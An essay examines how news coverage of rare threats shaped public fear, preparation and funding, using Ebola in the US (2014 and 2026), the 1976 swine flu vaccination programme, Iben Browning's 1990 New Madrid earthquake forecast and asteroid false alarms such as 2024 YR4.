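The first patient diagnosed with Ebola in the United States had travelled from Liberia to Dallas, where he died. Two nurses who treated him caught the disease, and a doctor fell ill in New York after working in Guinea. According to a report cited in *Perceptions and plans for prevention of Ebola*, the main television news networks broadcast about 1,000 segments on Ebola between 3 October and 5 November 2014, or about 250 for each of the four cases.

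Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, compared US news coverage of Ebola with internet searches and tweets about it over the six weeks to 31 October 2014. They measured coverage by the number of Ebola videos that Fox News and MSNBC released each day. Almost nobody in the United States had Ebola, so the searches reflected public interest rather than illness.

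They adapted a standard model of how diseases spread. *S* is the number of people who might become interested, *I* the number who are interested and about to search, and *R* the number who have searched and moved on. *V* is the number of news videos a day and *N* is the US population:

Daily change in *S* = −β*V* × *S*/*N*

Daily change in *I* = β*V* × *S*/*N* − γ*I*

Daily change in *R* = γ*I*

The parameter β sets how many searches a video prompts, and 1/γ is the average delay before someone searches, about 0.7 days for the word "Ebola". A fuller version of the model let interest spread from person to person and let people become interested again, but the researchers found no significant evidence of either.

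| Search | Searches in six weeks | Searches prompted by one early video |
|---|---|---|
| "Ebola" | 26.1 million | 22,000 |
| "Ebola symptoms" | 4.2 million | 4,000 |
| "Do I have Ebola" | 22,200 | 25 |

Each early video also prompted about 180 tweets in a sample that contained at most 1% of all tweets.

In the model, interest fades because each person searches only once. About 12% of Americans, or 38 million people, could initially be prompted to search for "Ebola". By the end of October, 26 million had searched, leaving about 12 million who could still be prompted. Another video would then prompt about 7,000 searches, down from 22,000 at the start.

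The model explained 65% to 76% of the variation in searches and tweets. A straight-line model without fading did almost as well for "Ebola" (70% compared with 73%) but much worse for "Do I have Ebola" (49% compared with 75%). When the researchers fitted both models to the first half of the period and used them to predict the second half, the model with fading predicted better every time.

It is less clear that the videos caused the searches. Changes in coverage tended to come before changes in searches, and the reverse model, in which searches prompted coverage, fitted much worse. But when a nurse falls ill, broadcasters report it and people search for it, and many would search even if they had seen no television. *Fear on the networks*, a study of 6.4 million tweets, found that surges followed new cases and the arrival of the disease in new areas. The model of coverage and searches has no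 term for such events, so its estimate of the videos' effect may include some of the effect of the events themselves.

### Attention or fear?

Towers and colleagues mostly measured attention rather than fear, despite the title of their article. People may search for "Ebola" out of curiosity, for a school project or to check a story they heard. The search that best suggests personal fear, "Do I have Ebola", was about 1,200 times rarer. The researchers did not analyse what emotions the tweets expressed.

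*Fear on the networks* gives a more direct measure of fear by looking at people's language, and found that words expressing fear seemed to become more common with new infections and deaths. Surveys are more direct still. *Vaccination hesitancy* cites polls in which 68% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about a large outbreak in the United States within a year, and the public ranked Ebola among the country's three most urgent health problems. Many people were evidently worried, but those who were "somewhat concerned" may not have changed their plans.

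Sell, Boddie and colleagues (2017), in *Media Messages and Perception of Risk for Ebola Virus Infection, United States*, examined news stories from July to November 2014 and found that many contained messages likely to make the risk seem greater. Because they studied the stories and not the audience, they conclude only that these messages may have increased concern.

### Travel bans, quarantine and emergency money

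Most Americans wanted stricter rules than the government adopted. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll in October 2014, about two-thirds supported restricting entry for people who had been in the affected countries. In a CBS News poll later that month, about 80% wanted citizens and legal residents returning from West Africa to stay in quarantine until it was clear they did not have Ebola.

The federal government sent most travellers from West Africa through five airports for screening, and health officials then monitored those at risk. A few states imposed their own quarantines. People with Ebola are not infectious before they have symptoms, so monitoring could protect the public with less burden than confining everyone. Quarantine and travel bans can also discourage doctors and nurses from going to help, which could prolong the epidemic and increase the risk to everyone.

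President Obama's administration asked Congress for $6.2 billion to respond to Ebola in November 2014. Congress approved $5.4 billion in December, most of it ($3.7 billion) for the international response, according to KFF. The vote came after the peak in searches, so political support outlasted at least the first surge of attention. It is harder to tell whether Congress acted because of the news coverage, since thousands of people were also dying in West Africa.

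### How long preparedness lasted

Most of the $5.4 billion paid for an emergency response, but some of the benefits lasted. American agencies helped test a vaccine in Guinea and Liberia, and health workers gave an Ebola vaccine to more than 236,000 people during Congo's 2018 to 2020 epidemic. Unspent money from 2014 helped pay for the American response to that epidemic, and the White House requested no emergency funds for it.

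That money was nearly lost. KFF's *The Latest Ebola Outbreak* reports that President Trump's administration asked Congress to cancel $252 million of it in May 2018, the month health officials identified an earlier outbreak in Congo. The White House also disbanded its global health security team that month.

The cuts in 2025 went much further. The administration dissolved USAID, the aid agency that had led earlier Ebola responses, and left the WHO. Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting effort, said the effort had "accidentally" cancelled Ebola prevention but quickly restored it. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2026) disputes that the funding came back. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation*, aid groups laid off workers trained in rapid response and safe burial, and a USAID official testified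 that superiors had told staff to give Ebola work a lower priority. By June 2026, the CDC had lost as much as a third of its staff, according to WBUR's *Inside a diminished CDC as it confronts Ebola* (2026).

The new epidemic in Congo began in May 2026. By mid-November it had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026), making it the second largest on record. It involves a different species of the virus, and no vaccine for that species was ready. The Chicago Council cites a New York Times report that closing USAID probably delayed detection of the epidemic.

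KFF found that the United States still responded about as fast as in earlier epidemics, pledging $375 million in emergency money within about two months, compared with $21 million in the first six months of the West African epidemic. This time the government also barred everyone who had recently been in Congo, including American citizens, from arriving on commercial flights, and it sent seven American aid workers to Kenya for quarantine.

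Public support for doing more is hard to judge. In a late-June KFF poll of 1,321 adults (SSRS, 2026), 40% said the government was doing too little to fight the outbreak in Africa, 18% said it was doing enough, and 42% were not sure. A week later, The Rockefeller Foundation's *As Ebola Surges, 3 in 4 Americans Back Restoring U.S. Aid* (2026) reported much stronger support in a poll the foundation had sponsored. People without a firm view of current policy may still agree when a pollster proposes more aid.

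In June the White House asked Congress for $1.4 billion. *Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress* (Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that $800 million of this was for humanitarian crises, including supplies, treatment and a quarantine centre in Kenya for exposed Americans, and $500 million was for global health security. Congress had approved none of it by late July. In November the White House sent Congress a list of extra items for a temporary spending bill. The list included $70 million for CDC to watch for biological threats and infectious diseases, and $5 billion for missile defence, according to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026).

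## Swine flu in 1976 and the New Madrid earthquake forecast of 1990: prevention for threats that did not arrive

In early 1976, American health officials found a new strain of influenza at an army base and feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government set out to vaccinate the entire population. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign when they learned that the vaccine might cause paralysis in rare cases. In 1990, a business consultant forecast a major earthquake in the central Mississippi Valley for early December. The earthquake didn't happen, but by then homeowners in Missouri alone had spent nearly $22 million on extra insurance.

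Both warnings were false alarms, though only the swine flu warning came from experts. Like Ebola in the United States in 2014, both threats got enormous news coverage in places where they did little or no direct harm.

### From Fort Dix to a national campaign

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey began falling ill. Most of the flu there was an ordinary strain called Victoria, but on 12 February the CDC's laboratory identified swine flu in four men. One of them had left his sickbed for a five-mile march and died. Later tests showed that 13 men had been ill with swine flu and that up to 500 may have been infected.

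At the request of the next health secretary, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg used files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), specialists worried because the virus had passed from person to person and hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies against it. It also resembled the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. But investigators found no spread in the surrounding towns, in other army camps or abroad, and even at Fort Dix the Victoria strain had displaced it.

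Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, so they needed an order within weeks to have it ready by autumn. CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo recommending that the government buy vaccine for the whole population, 213 million people, and inject it within three months, at a cost of $134 million. He treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, although only the first was urgent. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

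On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked a room of experts, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, for a show of hands. Every hand went up, and Ford announced the programme that afternoon. Congress approved $135 million within three weeks, by 354 votes to 12 in the House and 61 to 7 in the Senate.

### How the odds changed on the way to the president

| March 1976 | Who | The chance of a pandemic |
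|---|---|---|
| 10th | Most of CDC's outside advisers | 2% to 20%, which they kept to themselves |
| 13th | Sencer, in his memo | "Strong possibility" |
| 15th | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 22nd | Officials briefing Ford | Possible, with the probability "unknown" |
| 24th | Ford, to the public | "Very real possibility" |

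The advisers gave Neustadt and Fineberg their percentages about two years later, when the advisers knew no pandemic had come, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they were. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most eminent advisers, had thought a pandemic very likely. But the memo and the note were written at the time, and they show that the claim grew stronger in five days without any new evidence.

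Mathews also merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. At 20% each, it was 1 in 25.

Sencer and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, avoided stating the probability of a pandemic because they thought it unscientific to put a number on a guess. Mathews thought the number hardly mattered, since no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

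The lack of a number did matter later, because an unknown probability can't fall. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed, and Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Suppose that Cooper had started at 10%, and had judged that a pandemic virus would have an 80% chance of showing itself somewhere by July. After months without a case, the estimate should have dropped to about 2%:

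(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 0.022

### Newspapers, Congress and another disease

The health department tracked 111 newspapers in 60 cities. The share of editorial comment that favoured the programme fell from 88% in April to 66% in May, before anyone outside the vaccine trials had been vaccinated. Critics had argued from the start that the case for vaccinating everyone was weak, and all three television networks had given them airtime.

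By late July the programme had nearly collapsed. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, the manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine without insurance, and Congress was reluctant to help. Then, on 1 August, the press began reporting a deadly respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For four days swine flu was a suspected cause, and a bill that would let people sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers moved rapidly through Congress. On 5 August CDC ruled out swine flu, and the House committee promptly set the bill aside. The Senate passed its own version five days later, and Ford signed it on 12 August.

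Neustadt and Fineberg credit what became known as Legionnaires' disease with saving the programme. The timing supports this, since the bill moved faster while swine flu was a suspected cause of the disease and stalled once it was no longer suspected. But Congress passed the bill after that, under pressure from Ford, so fear was not the only reason it passed.

At the end of August, a Gallup poll found that 93% of Americans had heard of the programme and 53% intended to be vaccinated. That disappointed CDC, because Cooper had promised Congress that the programme would aim to vaccinate 95%. Still, more than half the public intended to be vaccinated against a disease that nobody was known to have caught since February. A single poll can't show how much of this willingness came from the news and how much from trust in vaccines or the government.

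### Deaths that followed vaccination by chance

Vaccinations began on 1 October. On 11 October, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after getting their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The local coroner told CBS that a bad batch of vaccine might have caused the deaths. The county and nine states suspended vaccinations, and a news agency began a national count of deaths.

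Donald Millar, who managed the programme at CDC, then gave reporters a figure that officials could have published in advance. Among Americans aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day. If clinics vaccinate a million people of that age, the number who will die within 24 hours by chance alone is:

1,000,000 × (10 to 12) ÷ 100,000 = 100 to 120

Among a million vaccinated people in their early seventies, about 200 to 240 would be expected to die by chance within 48 hours of vaccination. CDC's last count was 41 people who had died of other causes after a flu shot. Chance would produce that many deaths in a single day among roughly 340,000 to 410,000 vaccinated people of that age. The true expected number could be lower, because people close to death tend not to visit vaccination clinics, or higher, because the programme made a special effort to reach the chronically ill.

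Even three deaths at one clinic could be chance. If a clinic vaccinates 1,000 people in their early seventies in a day, about 0.11 deaths would be expected among them in the next 24 hours, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 4,900. That is very unlikely at any particular clinic but quite likely somewhere among several thousand such sessions. Chance is a much weaker explanation if all three die within an hour or two, so it was sensible to test the batch. Laboratories found nothing wrong with it.

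Health officials blamed the press for the scare. The journalism scholar David Rubin analysed samples of that week's television and newspaper coverage, and Columbia Journalism Review (1977) ran his article with the line "The press was not in a critical condition". The pun seems to mean that reporters asked too few questions, which is a different fault from sensationalism. Neustadt and Fineberg watched recordings of the network news and found little fault with the coverage. They blame the officials, who had expected such deaths but had not warned the public for fear of putting people off.

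The scare subsided on 14 October, when Ford was vaccinated on television and most of the suspended programmes prepared to restart. Polls showed that the share of people who intended to be vaccinated gradually fell, but weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million in the week of the Pittsburgh deaths to 6.4 million in the second week of November. Pittsburgh eventually vaccinated nearly 43% of its adults, compared with 23% in Philadelphia and 10% in Houston.

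The scare may still have slowed vaccination, because more clinics were opening and the numbers might have risen faster without it. But the programme continued through several days of alarming news, even in the city where the deaths occurred.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome and the end of the programme

In the third week of November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that spreads up the body and is occasionally fatal. The doctor had just heard about the possible link to vaccination on an educational cassette tape. CDC was not interested in a single case, but Minnesota found three more within a week, and reports followed from Alabama and New Jersey. CDC then surveyed neurologists in 11 states and found signs of a higher risk among vaccinated people.

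Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December. By January, CDC's data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome 11 times as likely, with about 1 case per 105,000 people vaccinated and 1 death per 2 million. Among the 40 million people vaccinated, that means about 380 cases and 20 deaths. These data were much stronger evidence than the Pittsburgh deaths, because they compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people. The ratio could still be somewhat too high if doctors who had heard of the link were more likely to report vaccinated patients.

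Officials stopped the programme before most people could have heard of the syndrome, so it did not end because news of the side effect turned the public against the vaccine. Officials had to describe the risk on consent forms but did not yet know how large it was, and after the autumn's troubles they could easily picture the television coverage of paralysed patients. Weekly vaccinations had already fallen to 2.3 million, but there were other reasons for that. No outbreak had appeared, few private doctors were taking part, and there was only enough of the children's vaccine for about one child in 12.

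About 27% of adults got the vaccine, roughly half the share who had told Gallup they intended to. The number vaccinated was also twice as high as in any earlier flu season.

### Was the 1976 decision reasonable?

In *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) write that whenever a new flu appears, officials must act while the threat still looks modest. They therefore have to weigh a small but nearly certain harm from acting against a large but uncertain harm from the disease.

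A rough calculation shows how small a chance of a pandemic could have justified vaccination. The 1957 pandemic, which was far milder than that of 1918, killed more than 60,000 Americans. Suppose that swine flu would have killed 60,000 out of 216 million people, and that the vaccine would have prevented 70% of deaths among those who took it. If a pandemic had come, vaccinating 40 million people would have saved:

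40 million × (60,000 ÷ 216 million) × 0.7 = about 7,800 lives

If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the advisers' lowest estimate, the vaccine would save about 156 lives on average, against 20 deaths from the side effect. At 20%, it would save about 1,560. The expected number of lives saved equals the number of deaths from the side effect when the chance of a pandemic is about 1 in 400. The calculation leaves out the patients who were paralysed but survived, the financial cost, and the measles and polio work from which the programme took staff. But it shows that people who thought a pandemic unlikely could reasonably have voted for the vaccine in March, even if they had known about the side effect.

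Stockpiling the vaccine and waiting was a more serious alternative than doing nothing. Sencer's staff argued that it would fail because a pandemic strain could spread across the country in less than two months, while vaccination would take two or three months, plus two weeks for each person to develop immunity. Alexander and, later, Sabin thought trained teams could vaccinate people much faster in an emergency. One state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that six weeks would have been enough to vaccinate everyone who could be reached in that state.

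Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that it was reasonable to start making the vaccine but a mistake to give it to everyone without clearer evidence of danger. The calculation supports a slightly more favorable judgment of the March decision, since even a 2% chance might have justified an early start, but a harsher one of the months that followed. By autumn there had been no outbreak anywhere, even during the southern hemisphere's winter, so the chance may well have been approaching 1 in 400, and the government had no rule for deciding when to stop.

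### Browning's earthquake forecast

The New Madrid seismic zone, named after a town in Missouri, produced a series of very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. Iben Browning, a consultant with a doctorate in zoology, forecast a 50% chance of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake there within two days of 2–3 December 1990. He reasoned that the sun and moon would be pulling unusually hard on the Earth's crust, which could set off a fault that was already close to slipping. He also believed that a 179-year cycle of tides had caused the earlier earthquakes and was about to peak again.

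*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), a history published by the US Geological Survey, reports that nearly all seismologists rejected the forecast. Browning had no qualifications in seismology and had never formally presented the prediction to scientists. He had made it in newsletters and in talks to business audiences. Tides strain the crust slightly, but researchers had found at most a weak link between tides and earthquakes.

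Browning's forecast of a 1 in 2 chance was also far above the ordinary risk. If earthquakes of that size struck the zone once a century on average, the chance of one in any given five days would be about 1 in 7,300. One earlier match with a tidal cycle is far too little evidence for such an increase.

Browning made similar forecasts for Tokyo and for a fault in California. An associate calculated an 87% chance that at least one of the three would come true, which matches three independent 50% chances (1 − 0.5³). Browning was also virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere in a band of latitudes around the northern hemisphere. According to Spence and colleagues, the Geological Survey's catalogue lists no earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

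### How the coverage grew

On 28 November 1989, the Memphis *Commercial Appeal* described Browning as a scientist who had "correctly predicted" the previous month's San Francisco earthquake, according to Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*. A table Browning had drawn up in 1985 was much less specific, listing about half a dozen periods of increased geological danger for the whole world over five years. Earthquakes are so frequent that some were likely to fall close to those dates.

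Browning also had one prominent academic supporter, David Stewart of a university earthquake centre in Missouri, who called him perhaps the most intelligent person he had ever met. A company used the remark to advertise recordings of a Browning interview, priced at up to $99. The advertisement also claimed that the interview had led the National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas to schedule earthquake drills. Drills make sense in a region with a real earthquake risk, but holding them around Browning's date made it look as if the authorities believed the forecast.

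By the first days of December, about 30 television and radio vans had arrived in New Madrid. Newspapers had also reported the seismologists' objections, so the public had heard both sides. But the seismologists' denial was inherently weak because they could not promise that there would be no earthquake that week, only that the risk was no higher than usual.

### What people did before the date

Spence and colleagues collected evidence of a large response:

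- State Farm, an insurance company, received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before 3 December, and about 50 a day afterwards.
- A Red Cross chapter in the St Louis area nearly used up its supply of 230,000 guides to earthquake preparation.
- Memphis State University's earthquake centre sent out 10,000 preparedness kits.
- School closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri pupils at home on 3 December.

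Science Musings (1990), a column published on the day the earthquake was forecast to strike, cites news reports that some factories were closing and many families had left the area. The lost school and work were secondary harm from a disaster that did not happen, though missing one day of school is a small loss for most pupils.

Staff answering phones at information centres described callers' "fear, anxiety, panic, hysteria". Some callers were surely terrified, but ringing an earthquake centre for advice, buying insurance or spending a few days with relatives isn't panic. These were moderate precautions for anyone who believed there was a 50% chance of a major earthquake, although it was a mistake to believe the forecast.

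### What lasted

Insurance applications collapsed after 3 December, probably because most people who wanted cover had just bought it. The drop therefore doesn't show that people lost interest in earthquakes when the forecast failed. Applications measure only new purchases, and one week at 2,000 a day brings in as many as 40 weeks at 50 a day. Unless customers cancelled in large numbers, more homes had insurance after the false alarm than before the forecast. People also still had the printed guides and bottled water after the date passed.

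The sociologist John Farley tried to measure the lasting effect more directly. According to the bookseller Powell's, he ran four surveys before and after the forecast date to track how much awareness and preparation lasted. The surveys covered the St Louis area and two smaller Missouri towns, from six weeks before the date until more than two years after it, according to the research-grant database Grantome.

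Asking the same questions over several years is much better than relying on memories or sales figures. But the "before" survey took place in mid-October 1990, after newspapers had been covering the forecast for almost 11 months, so it came too late to provide a normal baseline. Preparation could have fallen between then and 1993 and still been higher than in 1989. There was also no obvious comparison group, since purchases of earthquake insurance rose even in Michigan and Nebraska. If preparation stayed high, later news or ordinary safety campaigns could have been responsible.

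In 1993 Spence and colleagues still listed the episode's long-term gains and losses for earthquake preparation as an open question. People still remembered it decades later. For KBIA's *30 Years Later* (2020), a listener who had been in first grade in 1990 vividly recalled the "earthquake prediction hysteria". But remembering the scare doesn't show that people had emergency supplies such as a torch and a first-aid kit.

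The effects of the swine flu programme were more mixed. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and might even have been positive, since millions of people had heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but they had no good data. The damage was clearer among politicians, journalists and doctors, many of whom remembered the programme as a fiasco. A network science reporter told them that CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press regarded as above suspicion, but had now lost that standing.

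Even so, the federal government continued to support flu vaccination. In February 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released vaccine for high-risk groups after an outbreak of Victoria flu, and the *Washington Post* praised how openly he had made the decision. A year later, the administration asked Congress for $15 million to vaccinate the old and the chronically ill. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a plan from "the same folks who brought us swine flu", and Congress had not approved the money when the study ended.

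Officials remembered 1976 when another new flu spread in 2009. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, finds that despite careful attention to the lessons of 1976, news reports, government messages and the public's view of the vaccine's safety still did not match. Because 33 years had passed, it would be hard to blame much of this mismatch on the 1976 false alarm.

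The two episodes make it plausible that coverage of a rare threat increases preparation, though neither is a clean test. The evidence that coverage of a rare side effect destroys support is weaker, because officials ended the swine flu programme themselves. The precautions may also explain the different aftermaths better than the news coverage does. Earthquake insurance and emergency supplies had injured nobody, and they were still useful after Browning's date passed because the region's real risk had not changed. Once the swine flu virus had vanished, the vaccine protected nobody, so even a very small risk of paralysis was hard to defend. People may forgive a false alarm, whether about an earthquake or an asteroid, more easily if the preparations were harmless and might still be useful.

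## Asteroids: false alarms, fear of panic and support for planetary defence

Asteroids are rocky bodies that orbit the Sun, and some of them cross the Earth's path. Planetary defence means finding the ones that might hit and, if necessary, pushing them off course or breaking them up. Nobody has confirmed a death from an asteroid, so most people know the hazard only from films and news reports. The most serious alarm of recent years came in early 2025, when astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3% chance of striking the Earth in 2032, then ruled out an impact within a week.

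Browning's earthquake forecast had no sound scientific basis. Asteroid alarms usually begin with careful calculations by scientists who expect the threat to disappear.

### The chance of an impact

*How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003) estimates the chances of an impact anywhere in the world during the twenty-first century. Chapman wrote it for a workshop of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

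| Diameter | Chance this century | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 m | About six impacts expected | Explosion high in the air, broken windows |
| Over 30 m | 40% | Trees and wooden buildings flattened within 10 km |
| Over 100 m | 1% | Crater about 1 km across, devastation around it |
| Over 300 m | 0.2% | Devastation of an area the size of a small country, or a huge tsunami |
| Over 1 km | 0.02% | Destruction of a whole region, perhaps a worldwide climate shock |
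| Over 3 km | Less than 0.002% | Collapse of civilization, most people dead in the aftermath |

About three-quarters of the smaller asteroids explode over the ocean. In 1908 one exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and blew down trees across at least 2,000 square kilometres, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). The first row of the table may be a little too reassuring, because an asteroid about 20 m across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people.

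Astronomers have already found most of the asteroids over 1 km across, and none of those will hit Earth this century. They know far less about the smaller ones. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* reports that astronomers have found about 16,000 near-Earth asteroids roughly the size of 2024 YR4 and think another 215,000 remain undiscovered.

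### Why the odds often rise before they fall to zero

When astronomers discover an asteroid, they have only a few nights of observations, and many slightly different orbits fit those observations. Over the following years these orbits spread apart, so on the day of a close approach the asteroid could be anywhere in a long, thin region of space. If every place in the region is equally likely, the chance of an impact is the share of the region that the Earth covers.

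Suppose the region is 1,300,000 km long. The Earth is about 13,000 km across, so the chance is 1%. More observations then cut the region in half. If the Earth lies in the half that astronomers have ruled out, the chance drops to zero. If it lies in the other half, the chance doubles, because the Earth now fills twice as large a share of what remains. Here is what would happen on average to 100 such asteroids:

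| Length of the region | Asteroids that could still hit | Chance for each | Expected impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300,000 km | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 650,000 km | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| 325,000 km | 25 | 4% | 1 |
| 162,500 km | 12.5 | 8% | 1 |

A rise from 1% to 4% is therefore not unusual. It happens to a quarter of these asteroids, and 24 out of 25 of those will miss. In reality the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of the region than at its ends, so the odds can also fall gradually, but the reason for the rise is the same.

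### False reports and the fear of panic

Chapman argues that officials are more likely to face a mistaken or exaggerated report than a dangerous impact. The table of chances supports this, since a 40% chance of an impact per century is about 1 in 200 a year, or 1 in 800 for an impact over land. Chapman counted at least three times in 2002 when much of the world's news media misreported asteroids, including one when the BBC wrongly said that an asteroid was on course to hit the Earth. Chapman also expected astronomers to announce one day an impact chance of about one in several hundred and need months to resolve it, which is close to what happened in 2025.

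The paper's claims about panic are much weaker. Chapman thought that worse reporting could easily cause mass panic within a decade. The main precedent in the paper is a brief "mass panic" in China in December 1989, after a mistaken story on national television. The paper covers it in one sentence, with no source and no description of what anyone did, so it is unclear whether people fled their homes or just stayed up late and telephoned their relatives.

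Karl (2023) argues in *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies* that fear of public panic is itself the danger, because it tempts officials to delay warnings. Karl lists much the same conditions for panic as Quarantelli, and adds that most people must see others dying before they believe they might die too. News of an asteroid that might arrive in eight years falls far short of these conditions. People who receive a warning more often do too little than panic, at least at first. They ask friends, look for a second source and wait for their families before they leave.

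Karl's account fits the research on panic in other disasters and is the better guide to what a warning would do. But it does not mention the Chinese case, which neither side has investigated and which remains unverified. Karl also repeats the sociologist Dennis Mileti's claim that disaster warnings have never caused panic, but a review of known cases cannot establish that this has never happened. Chapman's milder claim, that a false alarm in the 1990s frightened some schoolchildren, is easy to believe and consistent with Karl's view.

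Warnings can also do harm without causing panic. Much of Karl's evidence concerns emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, in which people have minutes or days to act, but an asteroid warning could last for years. SpaceNews describes a workshop in California at which social scientists discussed the harm such a warning could do, including an economic slowdown. Giesecke and colleagues assumed that investors would demand a discount on property in a city after a dirty bomb. If investors did the same in a city that an asteroid might hit, the loss could be large even if everyone stayed calm, though nobody has measured this.

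The workshop also suggested that warnings could become counterproductive if they routinely proved false. Karl, again following Mileti, expects no such effect as long as officials explain each false alarm. That seems reasonable for one alarm every twenty years, but less certain for one every few months.

### Could a small impact have effects like those of September 2001?

Chapman suggests that even an impact with a modest death toll could have repercussions like those of the September 2001 attacks. Television would make distant viewers feel that they could be next. Victims would look for someone to blame and ask why governments had not found and deflected the asteroid, as they could in principle have done.

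The comparison with the attacks is less convincing for travel and business than for politics. After the attacks, people feared that terrorists would strike again, and they could avoid aeroplanes. One asteroid impact does not make another more likely, and people would have no obvious activity to avoid, since the next asteroid could fall anywhere. The Los Angeles survey also found people much more willing to return to a city after an earthquake than after a dirty bomb, and an asteroid impact, like an earthquake, is a natural hazard. The Chelyabinsk impact, the closest real test, did not cause anything like the long slump in American air travel that followed the attacks. But nobody died at Chelyabinsk, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to an impact that killed thousands.

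An asteroid impact is one of the few natural disasters that are preventable even in principle. If one happened, people could blame a government that had cut its search programme, and it would have a hard time defending the cut. A burst of spending like the one on domestic security after 2001 seems quite possible.

### What estimates of the risk leave out

Chapman could only outline the indirect effects of an impact, and other researchers have done little better. Baum (2018) surveyed the literature in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* and found that it concentrates on physical and environmental effects, although researchers recognize that the human consequences are a major uncertainty. They understand direct injuries fairly well but know much less about what would happen to people if an impact changed the climate. They often assume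 a threshold above which civilization would suffer a global catastrophe, but Baum doubts that anyone knows where this threshold is, or even whether it exists.

Some consequences are missing altogether, including the possibility that a government might mistake an exploding asteroid for an attack and start a nuclear war. Chapman gives the example of an asteroid that exploded over the Mediterranean on 6 June 2002 with the force of 25,000 tons of TNT, when India and Pakistan were close to war. Had it exploded over Kashmir, one side might have taken it for a bomb. American satellites can tell an asteroid explosion from a bomb, but Chapman did not know whether the information would reach other countries in time.

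Baum proposes treating any asteroid over 1 m across as a possible trigger for such a war. About 40 of these arrive every year, so the chance that any one of them starts a war must be tiny. But the absence of a war is only limited evidence that the overall risk is low, because fifty years without one would show only that the annual risk is probably below about 6%, and the danger is concentrated in the few weeks when tensions between two nuclear powers are already high.

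False alarms are another neglected cost. Sommer (2004), a policy analysis from the RAND graduate school, includes the public's response in a cost-benefit model of the asteroid hazard. It criticizes earlier work for treating uncertain costs as zero, and for mentioning an impact's low probability but concentrating on its terrible consequences.

Suppose astronomers issue a warning whenever the chance of impact reaches 1%. If their odds are right, they will issue 99 false alarms for every real impact. If each false alarm costs $200 million in lost business, the total is about $20 billion for each impact they correctly foresee. That is well worth it if the warning saves a large city, but not if the asteroid would have fallen in a desert. Both the $200 million and the comparison are invented, since nobody knows what an alarm costs.

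Sommer examines one possible remedy: reassuring the public by demonstrating that a deflection would work. NASA carried out such a demonstration in 2022, when its DART spacecraft deliberately hit a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. Sommer also argues that people who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them. NASA doesn't meet that standard, because it both calculates the odds of an impact and receives the money for planetary defence.

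### The alarm over 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reconstructed what followed for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

Astronomers rate asteroids on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1, and they usually drop back to 0 quickly. To reach level 3, an asteroid must have at least a 1% chance of hitting and be large enough to cause local destruction. Before 2025 only one asteroid had reached that level, a much larger one called Apophis, whose chance of impact peaked at 2.7% in 2004.

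| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | 0.05% | Discovery |
| 21 January | 0.55% | Odds still rising, contrary to the usual pattern |
| 27 January | Over 1% | Three centres agree, and the rating goes to level 3 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | Astronomers formally notify the United Nations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 20 February | Well below 1% | New observations move the likely path away from the Earth |
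| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA sends out the all-clear |

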